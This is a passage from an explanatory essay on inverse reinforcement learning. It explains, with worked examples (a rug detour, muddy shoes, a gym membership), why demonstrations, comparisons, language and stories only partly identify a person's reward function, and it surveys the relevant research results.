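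Demonstrations narrow down the reward least when the person always acts optimally. If she takes the detour every day, any rug penalty and window reward that add up to at least 2 will explain it. In general, any reward function with the same best actions fits, no matter how far short the other actions fall. The reward is even less constrained in places she never goes. Inside a room she never enters, it could be almost anything, so long as it doesn't make going in worthwhile. Skalse and colleagues also assume that a person with several equally good options sometimes takes each of them. If she always takes the same one out of habit, an observer can't tell that the others are just as good.

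Boltzmann-rational behaviour is more informative than perfect behaviour because the frequency of mistakes shows how strongly the person prefers one route to the other. If she takes the detour on 73% of days, the rug penalty and the window reward add up to exactly 3, whereas perfect behaviour only shows that they add up to at least 2. Demonstrations still cannot rule out potential shaping or, when actions have uncertain results, a change that Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. Suppose the person has muddy shoes, and half of all crossings leave a stain. Under A, the average penalty for crossing is 3. The penalty could be 6 for a stain and 0 for a clean crossing, 3 either way, or 0 for a stain and 6 for a clean crossing. She chooses her route before she knows whether she will leave a stain, so only the average affects what she does.

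A person can also say which of two recorded trajectories is better. If the recordings show whole walks from the doorway to the kitchen, her answers can't distinguish A from C, because C raises both returns by 3. Her answers about shorter clips can distinguish them. Suppose she compares one step onto the rug with one step onto bare floor. Under A the returns are −4 and −1, so she picks the bare floor 95% of the time. Under C the returns are equal, so she picks it half the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of clips of any length would determine the reward of every step that can happen.

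That is a strong result, but it depends on the person making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes. If she prefers one clip 73% of the time, the difference in return is 1, and if she prefers it 99% of the time, the difference is about 4.6. A person who never made a mistake would choose the better clip every time in both cases, so her comparisons would reveal only the order of the clips. The order is not always enough to decide what to do. If she ranks a clean crossing above the detour and the detour above a stained crossing, we can't tell from her ranking whether a 50% risk of a stain is worth taking.

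Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes may not follow the Boltzmann formula and that real datasets are finite. They also assume that β is known. If it isn't, doubling every reward and halving β predicts the same choices, though this changes only the scale of the reward function and not which option has the highest reward. The person also has to judge each clip on its own, without considering where the step leads, which may be hard for someone who can see that the kitchen is on the other side of the rug.

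### When the ambiguity does no harm

A robot that fetches things for this person in this room doesn't need to know whether she dislikes the rug or likes the view. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, and the robot acts in the same environment with the same discount factor, every reward function that fits her behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward function does, so the robot can use any of them.

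The guarantee is weaker if the person is perfectly optimal. The candidates then agree on the best policy but, except in trivial environments, not on how to rank the rest. Suppose there is also a way through the garden that takes 20 steps. With a rug penalty of 3, crossing the rug has a total penalty of 7, which is much better than the garden. With a rug penalty of 100, the total is 104, which is much worse. The detour has a total penalty of 6 and is the best route in both cases, so a person who always takes it provides no evidence about which of the other two she would prefer. This matters because reinforcement learning often doesn't find the best policy, and a robot that misses the detour should still take the better of the other two routes.

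Both guarantees require the person to behave as the model assumes, which Skalse and Abate call unrealistic. The guarantees also require "the same environment", meaning that each action must lead to the same results with the same probabilities. A machine that learned from novels and films would almost never meet this condition, because its body and options would differ from those of the people it had read about or watched. Much of the point of building it would be to do things that those people couldn't.

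### New surroundings

Russell wanted to learn rewards instead of copying behaviour because a reward should still apply when the environment changes. But Skalse and colleagues prove that behaviour in one environment does not determine the expected reward of an action that has different consequences in a new one. Whatever expected rewards we assign to such actions in the new environment, some reward function gives exactly those values and still fits all the behaviour that the true reward function produces in the old environment.

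The muddy shoes example shows how this is possible. In the old environment, half of all crossings leave a stain, and the person's behaviour shows that crossing has an average reward of −3. Suppose a doormat cuts the risk of a stain to 40%. One reward function that fits the old behaviour gives −68 for a stain and +62 for a clean crossing, which average −3. With the doormat, the expected reward for crossing becomes 0.4 × (−68) + 0.6 × 62 = +10, so a robot using this function would go out of its way to walk on the rug. Other pairs of rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well would make the new expected reward −10, or a million.

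In their version of the result, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that reward functions which fit the old behaviour equally well can be the maximum distance of 1 apart in the new environment. This holds however small the difference between the two environments, even if it is confined to a single state.

This problem is probably less serious in practice than it sounds. If the doormat cut the risk only from 50% to 49%, the rewards would have to be about −653 and +647 to produce the same +10. Most IRL programs have a penalty or a prior that discourages such large numbers. With rewards of ordinary size, such as −6 for a stain and 0 for a clean crossing, the expected reward would move only from −3 to −2.94. The theorem shows that behaviour alone doesn't rule out extreme reward functions. In practice, the programmer's preference for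 small numbers rules out most of them, and it works reasonably well when the change in the environment is small.

After a big change, even ordinary reward values can lead to different actions. If the robot wears felt slippers that cut the risk of a stain to 10%, crossing is as bad as 0.6 extra steps if the person minds only stains, and as bad as 3 if she minds every crossing equally. The detour takes 2 extra steps, so the robot should cross in the first case and walk round in the second.

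The theorem also relies on rewards that vary with the next state, as Skalse and colleagues point out. If the designer allows only one reward for each state and action, it can't be redistributed among next states, and crossing the rug carries a penalty of 3 whatever happens. But this removes the ambiguity by assuming an answer. The penalty was an average that included a 50% risk of a stain, and it stays at 3 even when the slippers have made a stain unlikely. If the person minds the stain rather than crossing the rug, the robot will keep taking a pointless detour.

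### Patience and impatience

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. In the earlier example with three states of potential 0, 10 and 0, shaping adds 9 to the first step and subtracts 10 from the second. For a person with γ = 0.9, the second term is discounted to −9 and the two cancel, so her behaviour can't show whether they are part of her reward. If the robot wrongly includes them and plans with γ = 0.8, they come to 9 − 8 = +1, and the route through the middle state looks better than it is. With a potential of 1,000 in the middle state, the false bonus is 100. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of error can arise with any two different discount factors, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next.

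An observer often doesn't know the person's discount factor. Suppose someone takes a 4-step route to the kitchen instead of a 6-step one. She may be impatient for a reward of 10 on arrival, and at γ = 0.9, getting there two steps sooner is worth about 1.4 to her. Or she may be perfectly patient but dislike walking. If each step has a reward of −0.7, avoiding two steps is also worth 1.4. The observer can't tell from this choice alone whether she is impatient or dislikes walking.

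Real people may not have a constant discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. This weight drops steeply at first and slowly later, so a person can make a plan and then prefer to abandon it partway through. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, enjoying the benefits has 30, and going home has 0. With k = 1, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 at the start, so the person joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

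What she does depends on how well she knows herself. Skalse and Abate describe three types of person. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* person buys the membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't buy the membership.

Now suppose a program watches the naïve person and knows exactly how she discounts. A completely different reward function would produce the same behaviour:

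| | Buying | Exercising | Enjoying the benefits | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate's example | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| A rival that fits equally well | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the rival version she likes buying memberships, mildly dislikes exercise and gets nothing out of being fit. Under both reward functions, buying is worth 1 more than going home at the start, and at the gym, exercising is worth 1 less than not exercising. With β = 1 she therefore buys a membership 73% of the time and exercises 27% of the time once she has one, in both cases. But the two reward functions lead to different plans if a robot plans on her behalf with steady discounting at γ = 0.9. Exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = +11 under the first, so the robot should get her to exercise, but it is worth −1 under the rival, so the robot should not.

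Skalse and Abate prove that this problem extends beyond the gym example. In nearly any environment where every episode ends, each reward function has alternatives that fit the same behaviour but call for a different policy under steady discounting, unless the person happens to discount the next step by the same factor as the planner. They leave open which of the three types is closest to real people, and a program that had to guess would have even less evidence than they do.

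When people put off exercise, inverse reinforcement learning has difficulty inferring whether they would be glad to have done it, the question that matters most to anyone trying to help them.

### Picking one reward function, or keeping them all

Economists have long dealt with the problem by setting one reward in advance, as the study of people reading a serial did when it set the reward for quitting at zero. Kang explains how knowing the reward for one action in each state determines the other rewards. The relative frequencies of the actions show how much better or worse each one is than the action whose reward is known. That reward then fixes the overall level of the returns, and the remaining rewards follow from those.

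Kang describes this as a normalisation that doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent, which is fair as long as the surroundings stay the same. In the rug example, setting the value of the view to zero gives hypothesis A, and setting the penalty for the rug to zero gives hypothesis C. The two hypotheses predict different behaviour once somebody boards up the window. Zero is a reasonable value for quitting a serial, but nobody can look up the value of a view, so the declared reward in the rug example is only a guess.

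AIRL is meant to work without declaring anything, because the program learns the potential, h, in the discriminator. Besides predictable results and a reward that depends only on the state, Kang requires that the states be suitably connected and covered by the data, and that training reach the exact point at which the discriminator can't tell the program's behavior from the expert's. If any of these four conditions fails, the reward is ambiguous again.

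*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a normalisation. It considers cases such as drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track while the car must later drive in a city. Hao and colleagues assume that the true reward is the same in both places and depends only on the state and the action, and they fix the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. They show that estimating the reward from the track and planning for the city together, rather than one after the other, makes the result much less sensitive to errors in the initial reward estimate. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agree with their analysis. But both procedures estimate the reward function selected by the normalisation, so if the normalisation is wrong, both arrive at the wrong reward function, and the joint procedure does so with less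 data.

A method can keep every reward function that is compatible with the demonstrations instead of choosing one. These functions make up the *feasible reward set*. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build this set from the demonstrations of several imperfect people. For each demonstrator, somebody states an upper limit ε on how far her return falls short of the best possible. The feasible set contains the reward functions that satisfy every limit, so adding a demonstrator can never make it larger.

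They also show when the set of possible reward functions must shrink. Suppose earlier demonstrators covered 100 combinations of state and action, and a new one spends 20% of her time on other combinations. The set must shrink if her ε is below 0.2/100 = 0.002. (The threshold is so small because rewards in this scheme are never negative and add up to 1 over all combinations.) If the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough, the set can shrink until it contains only reward functions under which the true best policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.

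The weak point is ε, because stating it accurately requires knowing how far each person falls short of the best possible return, measured by a reward function nobody knows yet. That may be feasible for a robot operator with a record of successes and failures, but it is hard to imagine for someone's conduct as a parent.

Even with correct limits, demonstrations can at best narrow the possible rewards to the set that a perfect demonstrator would leave, and that set still contains rewards that explain nothing. Requiring rewards to add up to 1 excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but it allows a reward that is the same for every state and action. All behavior is exactly optimal under such a reward, so no demonstrator can rule it out, and Kim and colleagues have to add further rules to keep their program from choosing it.

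## How different kinds of evidence are combined

A thousand more walks through the same room would leave A and C equally well supported, but a walk through a different room could separate them. Suppose a second room has the same rug and the same two routes but no window. The person should still walk round the rug if A is right, because a rug tile has a penalty of 3, but she should cross it if C is right, because the detour no longer has a view. She might also say something about the rug, or press a button to stop a robot that is about to walk on it. To use all this evidence, a program needs a way to weigh walks, statements and button presses against one another.

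### One formula for five kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues call their solution *reward-rational choice*. They treat every piece of evidence, from a walk to the press of a switch, as a Boltzmann-rational choice from a choice set. The reward of an option is the average return of the trajectories in its grounding:

$$P(c \mid R, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[G(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[G(\xi)]\big)}$$

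Here ψ(c) is the grounding of option c.

| Evidence | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: she walks round the rug | Every walk she could have taken | The walk itself |
| Comparison: she prefers one clip to another | The two clips | The clips themselves |
| Sentence: "keep off the rug" | The sentences she might have said | All walks that comply, equally weighted |
| Switching the robot off | Pressing the switch, or doing nothing | Pressing: the path so far, then standing still. Doing nothing: the path the robot was about to follow |
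| The state of a room: the rug is clean | The states she might have left the room in | All past behaviour that ends in that state, equally weighted |

The choice set, here the things the person could have said, strongly affects how a sentence should be interpreted. A robot that never leaves the doorway literally obeys "keep off the rug", but if the person had wanted it to stay put, she would probably have said so. Suppose "keep off the rug" stands for either taking the detour or standing still, and the alternative was "stay there". If reaching the kitchen is worth 10 to her, the detour is worth 4 and standing still is worth 0. The sentence then averages 2 against 0 for "stay there", and she says it 88% of the time. If reaching the kitchen is worth nothing, the sentence averages −3 and she says it 5% of the time. She is therefore almost 19 times as likely to say "keep off the rug" in the first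 case as in the second, even though the sentence doesn't mention the kitchen. Jeon and colleagues point out that their formula is equivalent here to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners infer what a speaker means from what she could have said instead.

Praise and scolding can go into the same formula. Studies found that people training robots reward and punish them according to how they did compared with expectations. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat praise as a choice of what the robot did, and scolding as a choice of what the person had expected it to do. Scolding is then evidence that the expected behaviour would have been better, though the program has to guess what that behaviour was.

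The last row of the table is the least convincing. A clean rug could mean the person walked round it, or that she crossed it and then spent an hour cleaning. Shah and others, who introduced this kind of evidence in 2019, add up the probabilities of the possible pasts, so an unlikely one hardly counts. Jeon and colleagues average the returns of the pasts first, so an unlikely one counts as much as any other. Suppose cleaning is as bad as 16 extra steps. Under A, the chance of a clean rug after one trip is 73% if we add up probabilities, but about 1 in 1,800 if we average. Averaging affects the comparison between hypotheses less, since the clean rug favours A over B by about 4.5 to 1 instead of 6.1 to 1. Still, giving every possible past equal weight is hard to defend as a model of how a room got into its present state.

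### Multiplying the probabilities

Once each piece of evidence has a probability under each reward function, combining them takes only Bayes' rule. The program multiplies the prior by all the probabilities:

$$P(R \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid R, C_i)$$

A and C now start at 0.50 each, and the added evidence is a film of the same person taking the detour in the second room. The returns under A are unchanged. Without the view, C has the same returns as B: −4 for crossing and −6 for walking round.

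| Evidence | Probability under A | Probability under C | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detours in the first room | the same | the same | 0.50 |
| A filmed detour in the second room | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| "Keep off the rug", said in the second room | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

The last row assumes that the person could have said either "keep off the rug" or "take the short way", both of which refer to walks that reach the kitchen. In this room, the first can only mean the detour and the second can only mean crossing the rug. She therefore chooses between the sentences with the same probabilities as between the routes, so "keep off the rug" counts for exactly as much as a second filmed detour.

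That is probably too much, since saying something takes less effort than doing it. The program can allow for this by using a different β for each source. If β is 0.5 for sentences and 1 for walks, the sentence raises A only to 0.93. If β is 0 for sentences, the program ignores them. But somebody has to choose these numbers or estimate them from data in which the true reward is known.

Multiplying also assumes that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given the reward, meaning that once we know what the person wants, a mistake in one piece makes a mistake in another no more or less likely. Films can easily break this assumption. Suppose a screenwriter has a character walk round the rug and then tell her son to keep off it. If the line and the detour both come from one decision about the plot, the line adds no evidence, and the probability of A should stay at 0.86. Copies also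 break the assumption. If a program counts ten copies of the same clip as ten detours, its odds for A will be about 75 million to one. The human record contains many quotations, remakes and reposts, so a program that multiplies all of this evidence together will be much too confident.

Jeon and colleagues identify a different dependence that a robot could use. When a robot can learn from several kinds of feedback, the person also chooses which kind to give. If she lunges for the off-switch when she could have calmly corrected the robot, her choice suggests that the robot was about to do something bad. The product formula takes the kind of feedback as given, so it leaves out this information. To include it, they propose *meta-choice*, which adds an earlier stage where the person picks a kind of feedback. This stage has its own value of β.

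### When a second source helps

When data are scarce, almost any further evidence helps, including more of the same kind. With unlimited data, a second source helps only if it can rule out a reward function that the first can't. Skalse and colleagues call two sources *incomparable* if each can separate some reward functions that the other can't. They prove that incomparable sources together leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward function than either does alone, because the reward function must fit both sets of data.

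For example, suppose the person with muddy shoes never makes mistakes, and half of her crossings would leave a stain. She always takes the detour, so the average penalty for crossing must be at least 2. She also ranks the detour below a clean crossing but above one that leaves a stain.

| Penalty if the crossing leaves a stain | Penalty if it doesn't | Fits her walks | Fits her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
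| 6 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 | no | yes |

Together, her walks and her ranking rule out the second and third rows, but the stain penalty could still be 6 or any larger number. The theorem guarantees that a second source of this kind reduces the ambiguity, but the reduction may be small.

With unlimited data, a second source of evidence adds nothing if the first is no more ambiguous than the second. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that unlimited comparisons of whole walks, with Boltzmann-rational mistakes, already determine everything that unlimited demonstrations could. Adding demonstrations would then only reduce the amount of data needed, although this can matter a lot in practice. The later section on experiments covers how much combining sources has helped.

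Skalse and colleagues add that most sources appear to be ambiguous in similar ways as long as the environment stays the same. The first room shows why. Suppose the person can stop a robot in the doorway before it crosses the rug. A stopped robot never reaches the kitchen, so the reward for arriving now matters, although the earlier examples could leave it out. Suppose arriving is worth 5 and standing still is worth 0. Under A, letting the robot cross is worth −2, so she stops it 88% of the time. Under C, it is worth +1, so she stops it 27% of the time.

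This looks like good evidence for A, but only if we already know that arriving is worth 5 under both hypotheses. If it is worth 5 under A and 2 under C, the two hypotheses agree completely:

| | Crossing | Walking round | Stopping in the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with arrival worth 5 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| C, with arrival worth 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

"Keep off the rug" doesn't help tell A from C in this room either. It refers to the detour, so she is as likely to say it under C as under A. Walks, sentences and the off-switch are all choices among the same three trajectories here, although they look like very different kinds of evidence. Only comparisons of shorter clips, such as single steps, would separate A from C.

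### Several environments

A second room often helps more than a second kind of evidence in the same room. The first room showed only that the penalty for a rug tile, p, and the value of the view, v, add up to 3. The second room has no view, so behavior there depends on p but not on v. If a Boltzmann-rational person takes the detour there on 73% of days, p is 3 and v is 0. If she takes it on only 12%, p is 0 and v is 3.

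Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that the learner can choose the environments, as a psychologist can design mazes for a mouse. They separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first comes from how rewards are represented. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets differ only in their zero point and scale. The second arises when an experiment is not informative enough, and better experiments can remove it. Amin and Singh show that a small, logarithmic number of experiments is enough if the learner can design any environment on a fixed set of states and actions and the agent always acts optimally, unless the agent has no preferences between states.

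Each experiment can halve the range of possible penalties, which helps explain why so few are needed. Suppose a person who never makes mistakes has a rug penalty somewhere between 0 and 16. In the first room, the detour takes 8 extra steps. If she takes it, the penalty is at least 8, so the detour in the next room takes 12 extra steps. Four rooms chosen this way are enough to find the penalty to within 1.

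Choosing the room also makes strongly held values easier to estimate. With a detour of 2 extra steps, estimating a rug penalty of 10 to within roughly 0.5 took about 12,000 trips. If the detour takes 10 extra steps, a Boltzmann-rational person crosses the rug half the time, and about 16 trips give the same precision. The rooms in an old film can't be changed, but a large archive may show somebody facing a detour of about the right length, and that one choice could provide as much information as hundreds of easy ones.

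Amin and Singh also consider a learner who can only pick from a fixed list of environments, which is closer to searching an archive. In that case, picking the most informative environment at each step is nearly as good as the best possible selection. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Amin and others showed in 2017 that suitably chosen environments can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant.

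Cao and colleagues' own result typically needs only two environments, because the person's mistakes also carry information. The one free number per state that a single environment leaves open, v(s), is the total return that a Boltzmann-rational person expects from state s onwards, including a bonus for keeping her actions varied. If the same person acts in two environments, there are two expressions for one reward function:

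$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P_1(s' \mid s,a)\, v_1(s')$$

$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} P_2(s' \mid s,a)\, v_2(s')$$

Setting them equal gives one equation for each combination of state and action. With a million states and five actions, there are 5 million equations for 2 million unknowns, which is plenty unless too many of the equations are redundant. Cao and colleagues prove that only one constant remains unknown if the two environments differ enough in where actions lead or in how the person discounts the future. They call such a pair *value-distinguishing*.

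Their condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a test that a computer can run. The test puts the coefficients of the equations into a matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent equations. Two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is one less than twice the number of states. All 100 of the paper's randomly generated pairs of environments, with 18 states each, had the required rank of 35. A pair of 100-square grids also passed, although they differed only in how often a move went astray (40% of the time in one and 20% in the other). Changing only the discount factor was also enough.

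Environments that pass the test can still give poor estimates if they are too alike. Suppose the second room does have a window, but with nine-tenths of the view. The first room then gives p + v and the second gives p + 0.9v, so v is ten times the difference between the two. An error of 0.1 in either estimate becomes an error of 1 in the value of the view. Cao and colleagues make the same point about their equations in general and note that estimates from real data always contain some error. Rolland and colleagues provide a stricter test for cases where the program has only estimated where actions lead.

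Sometimes the data show people's choices under only one set of conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, with little variation over the years. Economists fitted a model of car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used it to predict the effects of other taxes. In the model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most people better off, bring in more revenue and reduce pollution. The forecast may well be right, but it relies more heavily on the model's assumptions because the data contain little direct evidence of how the same buyers behave when new cars are cheap.

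### Several people

Both papers state their results for two or more experts, but the mathematics only requires that the experts share a reward function and make the same kind of mistakes, and that the observer knows how each one discounts the future. So the experts may be different people, or one person whose surroundings change, as Rolland and colleagues suggest.

If the film of the second room shows somebody else, her detour is evidence about *her* reward function. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she has the same tastes as the first person, and that otherwise she is equally likely to be an A or a C, whatever the first person is. The filmed detour then raises the probability that the first person is an A to only 0.68, instead of 0.86. A library of films contains many environments, but it rarely shows one person in many of them. A program that pools the characters to get the variety it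 needs is assuming that they all want the same things.

### What nobody can influence

Observing even an unlimited number of people with identical tastes would not fully determine their rewards. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an *exogenous* variable, one that changes regardless of what anybody does, such as the weather. Suppose we add 5 to a person's reward at every step on sunny days, whichever action she takes. She can't make the sun shine, so every option improves by the same amount and her choices stay the same. Records of her behaviour can't show whether she has this bonus, whatever the climate.

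This ambiguity is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues tested a grid with a wind that pushed the walker around. After four experts in different winds, further experts added no information. The reward was still ambiguous, but it was good enough to plan the best route under a new pattern of wind. Ambiguity was also harmless in a model of a company that invests under unpredictable swings in productivity. The rank was 552, far below the required 799, yet all the remaining reward functions predicted the right behaviour in a third environment with much larger swings. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, the data identified it exactly. This worked because the list of quantities was correct, which the researchers knew because they had built the model.

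The ambiguity is no longer harmless when a machine can control something that the people in the record could not. A machine that could bring sunshine or rain would need to know which people prefer, but any amount of film of people putting up umbrellas would show only that they prefer being dry to being wet in the rain. Comparisons can reveal which weather people prefer, because a person can rank two trajectories that she could never have chosen between in life. For example, she can watch the same walk in sunshine and in rain and say which she prefers.

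## Inferring reward from text

People also write about things they can't choose, such as the weather. The hard part is turning a sentence like "I miss the sun" into a statement about rewards. That was easy for "Keep off the rug" because the person had only two sentences to choose from. Most writers choose from far more sentences, and few of them are writing to a machine.

### Comments to a machine that is learning

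When a person comments on what a machine has just done, the program at least has a good idea of what she is talking about. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let people comment in any words they liked. Their program reduces each comment to two things. The *sentiment*, ζ, is a number for how positive the comment sounds, and the *target features*, f, are the things the comment is about. The program then treats the sentiment as a noisy reading of the reward:

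$$\zeta = \theta \cdot f + \text{noise}$$

Linear regression finds the weights θ that best explain the sentiments, much as IRL finds the weights that best explain a person's choices.

Grounding a comment means finding f, the features it refers to, and the method depends on the kind of comment. "Good job" is about the learner's last trajectory, so f lists the features of that trajectory. "Top left would have been better" is about something the learner could have done, so f lists the features of the objects in the top left. "I think Yellow is bad" mentions the feature, yellow, directly.

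The experiment was a computer game. In each of ten rounds, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher, who could message the learner after each round, could see what the shapes were worth. Sumers and colleagues first ran the game with 104 pairs of people, then replaced the human learners with programs.

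Suppose the first comment is "The light-blue squares are high valued", which the sentiment scorer rates at +13. The program starts with an estimate of 0 for light-blue squares, give or take 5. It assumes that comments contain little noise, so this one comment moves the estimate to 12.7, give or take 0.7. No object in the game is worth that much. The program converts warmth of tone into points at a fixed rate, but people differ in how warmly they speak.

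Praise for a whole round is harder to use. Suppose the first comment is instead "Keep it up excellent" (+17), after a round in which the learner collected one pink square and one blue circle. The program estimates the value of each at about 16, even if the circle lost points. It needs comments on other rounds to tell their values apart.

Sumers and colleagues also built a "pragmatic" version with two rules about conversation. If a comment names something without any sentiment, such as "pink circles", the program counts it as praise. And after every comment, it lowers its estimates for the features that the comment didn't mention, since a teacher presumably mentions what matters. A third program was a small neural network, trained on the games between people to predict the teacher's weights directly. The researchers then paired 148 new teachers with the three programs:

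| Learner | Average share of the highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Sentiment and regression | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Sentiment and regression, with the two rules | 42.8% |
| A person (from the first experiment) | 44.3% |

The two rules added about 8 points and brought the program close to the human learners, although the humans had the advantage of seeing their scores. The neural network misread negative descriptions of features, which were rare in its training data. These results come from a very small world, in which the sentiment programs used a hand-made word list to identify colours, shapes and corners of the screen. The researchers tuned the strength of the rules by trying many settings. A current language model would presumably handle the wording better, but someone would still have to decide how many points a warm remark is worth.

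Teachers also moved from describing which shapes were good to plain praise and criticism as the learners improved. The kind of comment is therefore evidence about how well the teacher thinks the learner is doing. Jeon and colleagues' meta-choice would use this information, but a simple regression leaves it out.

A request can reveal more than the choice it asks for. Consider a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive. The choice alone fits a liking for JetBlue and a liking for expensive flights equally well. But she could have said "the expensive flight", and she didn't. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, use this with a model of how speakers choose an utterance u:

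$$P(u \mid \theta) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

The first term is the probability that she would say u to get the flight she wants now. The second is the probability that she would say it to describe her tastes in general, and α is the weight on the first term. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both phrases identify the flight equally well, so the first term is 0.5 for either kind of customer. A customer describing her tastes would say "JetBlue" 80% of the time if she likes JetBlue and 20% if she likes expensive flights. At α = 0.5, the probability of hearing "JetBlue" is then 0.65 from the first customer and 0.35 from the second. If the two were equally likely at the start, the program now assigns a 65% probability to her liking JetBlue, compared with 50% if α were 1.

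Lin and colleagues tested the model on a flight-booking game between crowdworkers, who produced 2,568 utterances. One player received secret weights on eight features, such as price and airline, and described the flights she wanted. The model then had to pick her best flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three. It was right 59.1% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. A version that used only the choices got 52.8%, and one that used only the descriptions of taste got 57.8%, so the descriptions helped more than the choices, and combining the two helped only a little. Knowing three of the eight weights perfectly and nothing about the rest would give 60.2%. The test used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so ordinary conversations would probably be harder.

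The choices became more useful as a game went on. Speakers mentioned their strongest preferences first and then kept repeating them, whereas each new choice carried some information about every feature.

In both experiments, the researchers assigned people their reward functions. This let them check the inferred rewards, which Ziebart and colleagues couldn't do with the taxi drivers. It also removed much of the difficulty, because people didn't have to work out what they wanted and had no reason to be embarrassed about it. Lin and colleagues leave people's real preferences to future work.

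### Stories as evidence

Most of the written record is about other people, and much of it is stories. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Vice that "we don't have a large corpus of moral behavior and immoral behavior" (*AI Can Learn Values from Reading*). He thinks stories can serve instead, because they contain so many examples of good and bad characters. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (Riedl and Harrison, 2016) proposes that a machine able to understand stories could learn a culture's unstated values. Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, turns stories into a reward signal for reinforcement learning.

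Stories are also easier for people to provide than demonstrations, because almost anyone can describe a trip to the chemist. Harrison and Riedl (2016) point out in *Learning From Stories* that people who demonstrate a task step by step need to know the machine's environment and how it works.

Quixote relies on an earlier program, Scheherazade, to read the stories. DARPA's *Sociocultural Training* describes how Scheherazade works. Contributors each write down how a familiar situation goes, in simple sentences with one event and one verb each. The program groups sentences with similar meanings into events and works out which events follow which. The result is a *plot graph*, a map of the ways the story can properly unfold. According to Innovation Toronto's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Quixote then converts the graph into rewards and punishments, so the machine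 earns reward for acting as the protagonist would.

In an invented example, a robot earns 10 for fetching a medicine and loses 1 for each step. Grabbing the medicine and running takes 3 steps, for a return of 7. Queueing, handing over the prescription and paying takes 8 steps, for a return of 2, so a robot that hasn't learned from stories will steal. If each of those three events earns an extra 3, the honest route returns 11 and the robot will queue. If each earns only 1, the honest route returns 5 and the robot will still steal. The stories show what people do at a chemist's, but in a scheme like this the designer has to decide how much following that procedure matters compared with speed. IRL would try to learn this from cases in which people were in a hurry.

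Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl tried Quixote in a small simulated world called Pharmacy World, in a paper also called *Learning from Stories*. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) summarises the work on Quixote as showing that agents could learn to avoid antisocial behaviour whenever possible, and adds that it used stories written to order, which are expensive. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues) later returned to the same problem of rewarding an agent for how it gets a result as well as for getting it.

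Frazier and colleagues wanted existing stories with good and bad behaviour labelled, and found them in *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has appeared in an American children's magazine since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name labels each action. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from the strip, replaced the names with pronouns, and trained language models on half of them to tell Gallant's behaviour from Goofus's.

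They then tested the models on the other half and on two unrelated sets of plots. One came from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of story ideas for writers, and the other from fans' summaries of science fiction. These are the results for BERT, the best model on the comic:

| Test | Accuracy | Correlation with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the comic | 91% | 0.82 |
| *Plotto*, no further training | 74% | 0.34 |
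| *Plotto*, after training on some of its plots | 84% | 0.54 |
| Science fiction, no further training | 65% | 0.38 |
| Science fiction, after training on some of its plots | 87% | 0.75 |

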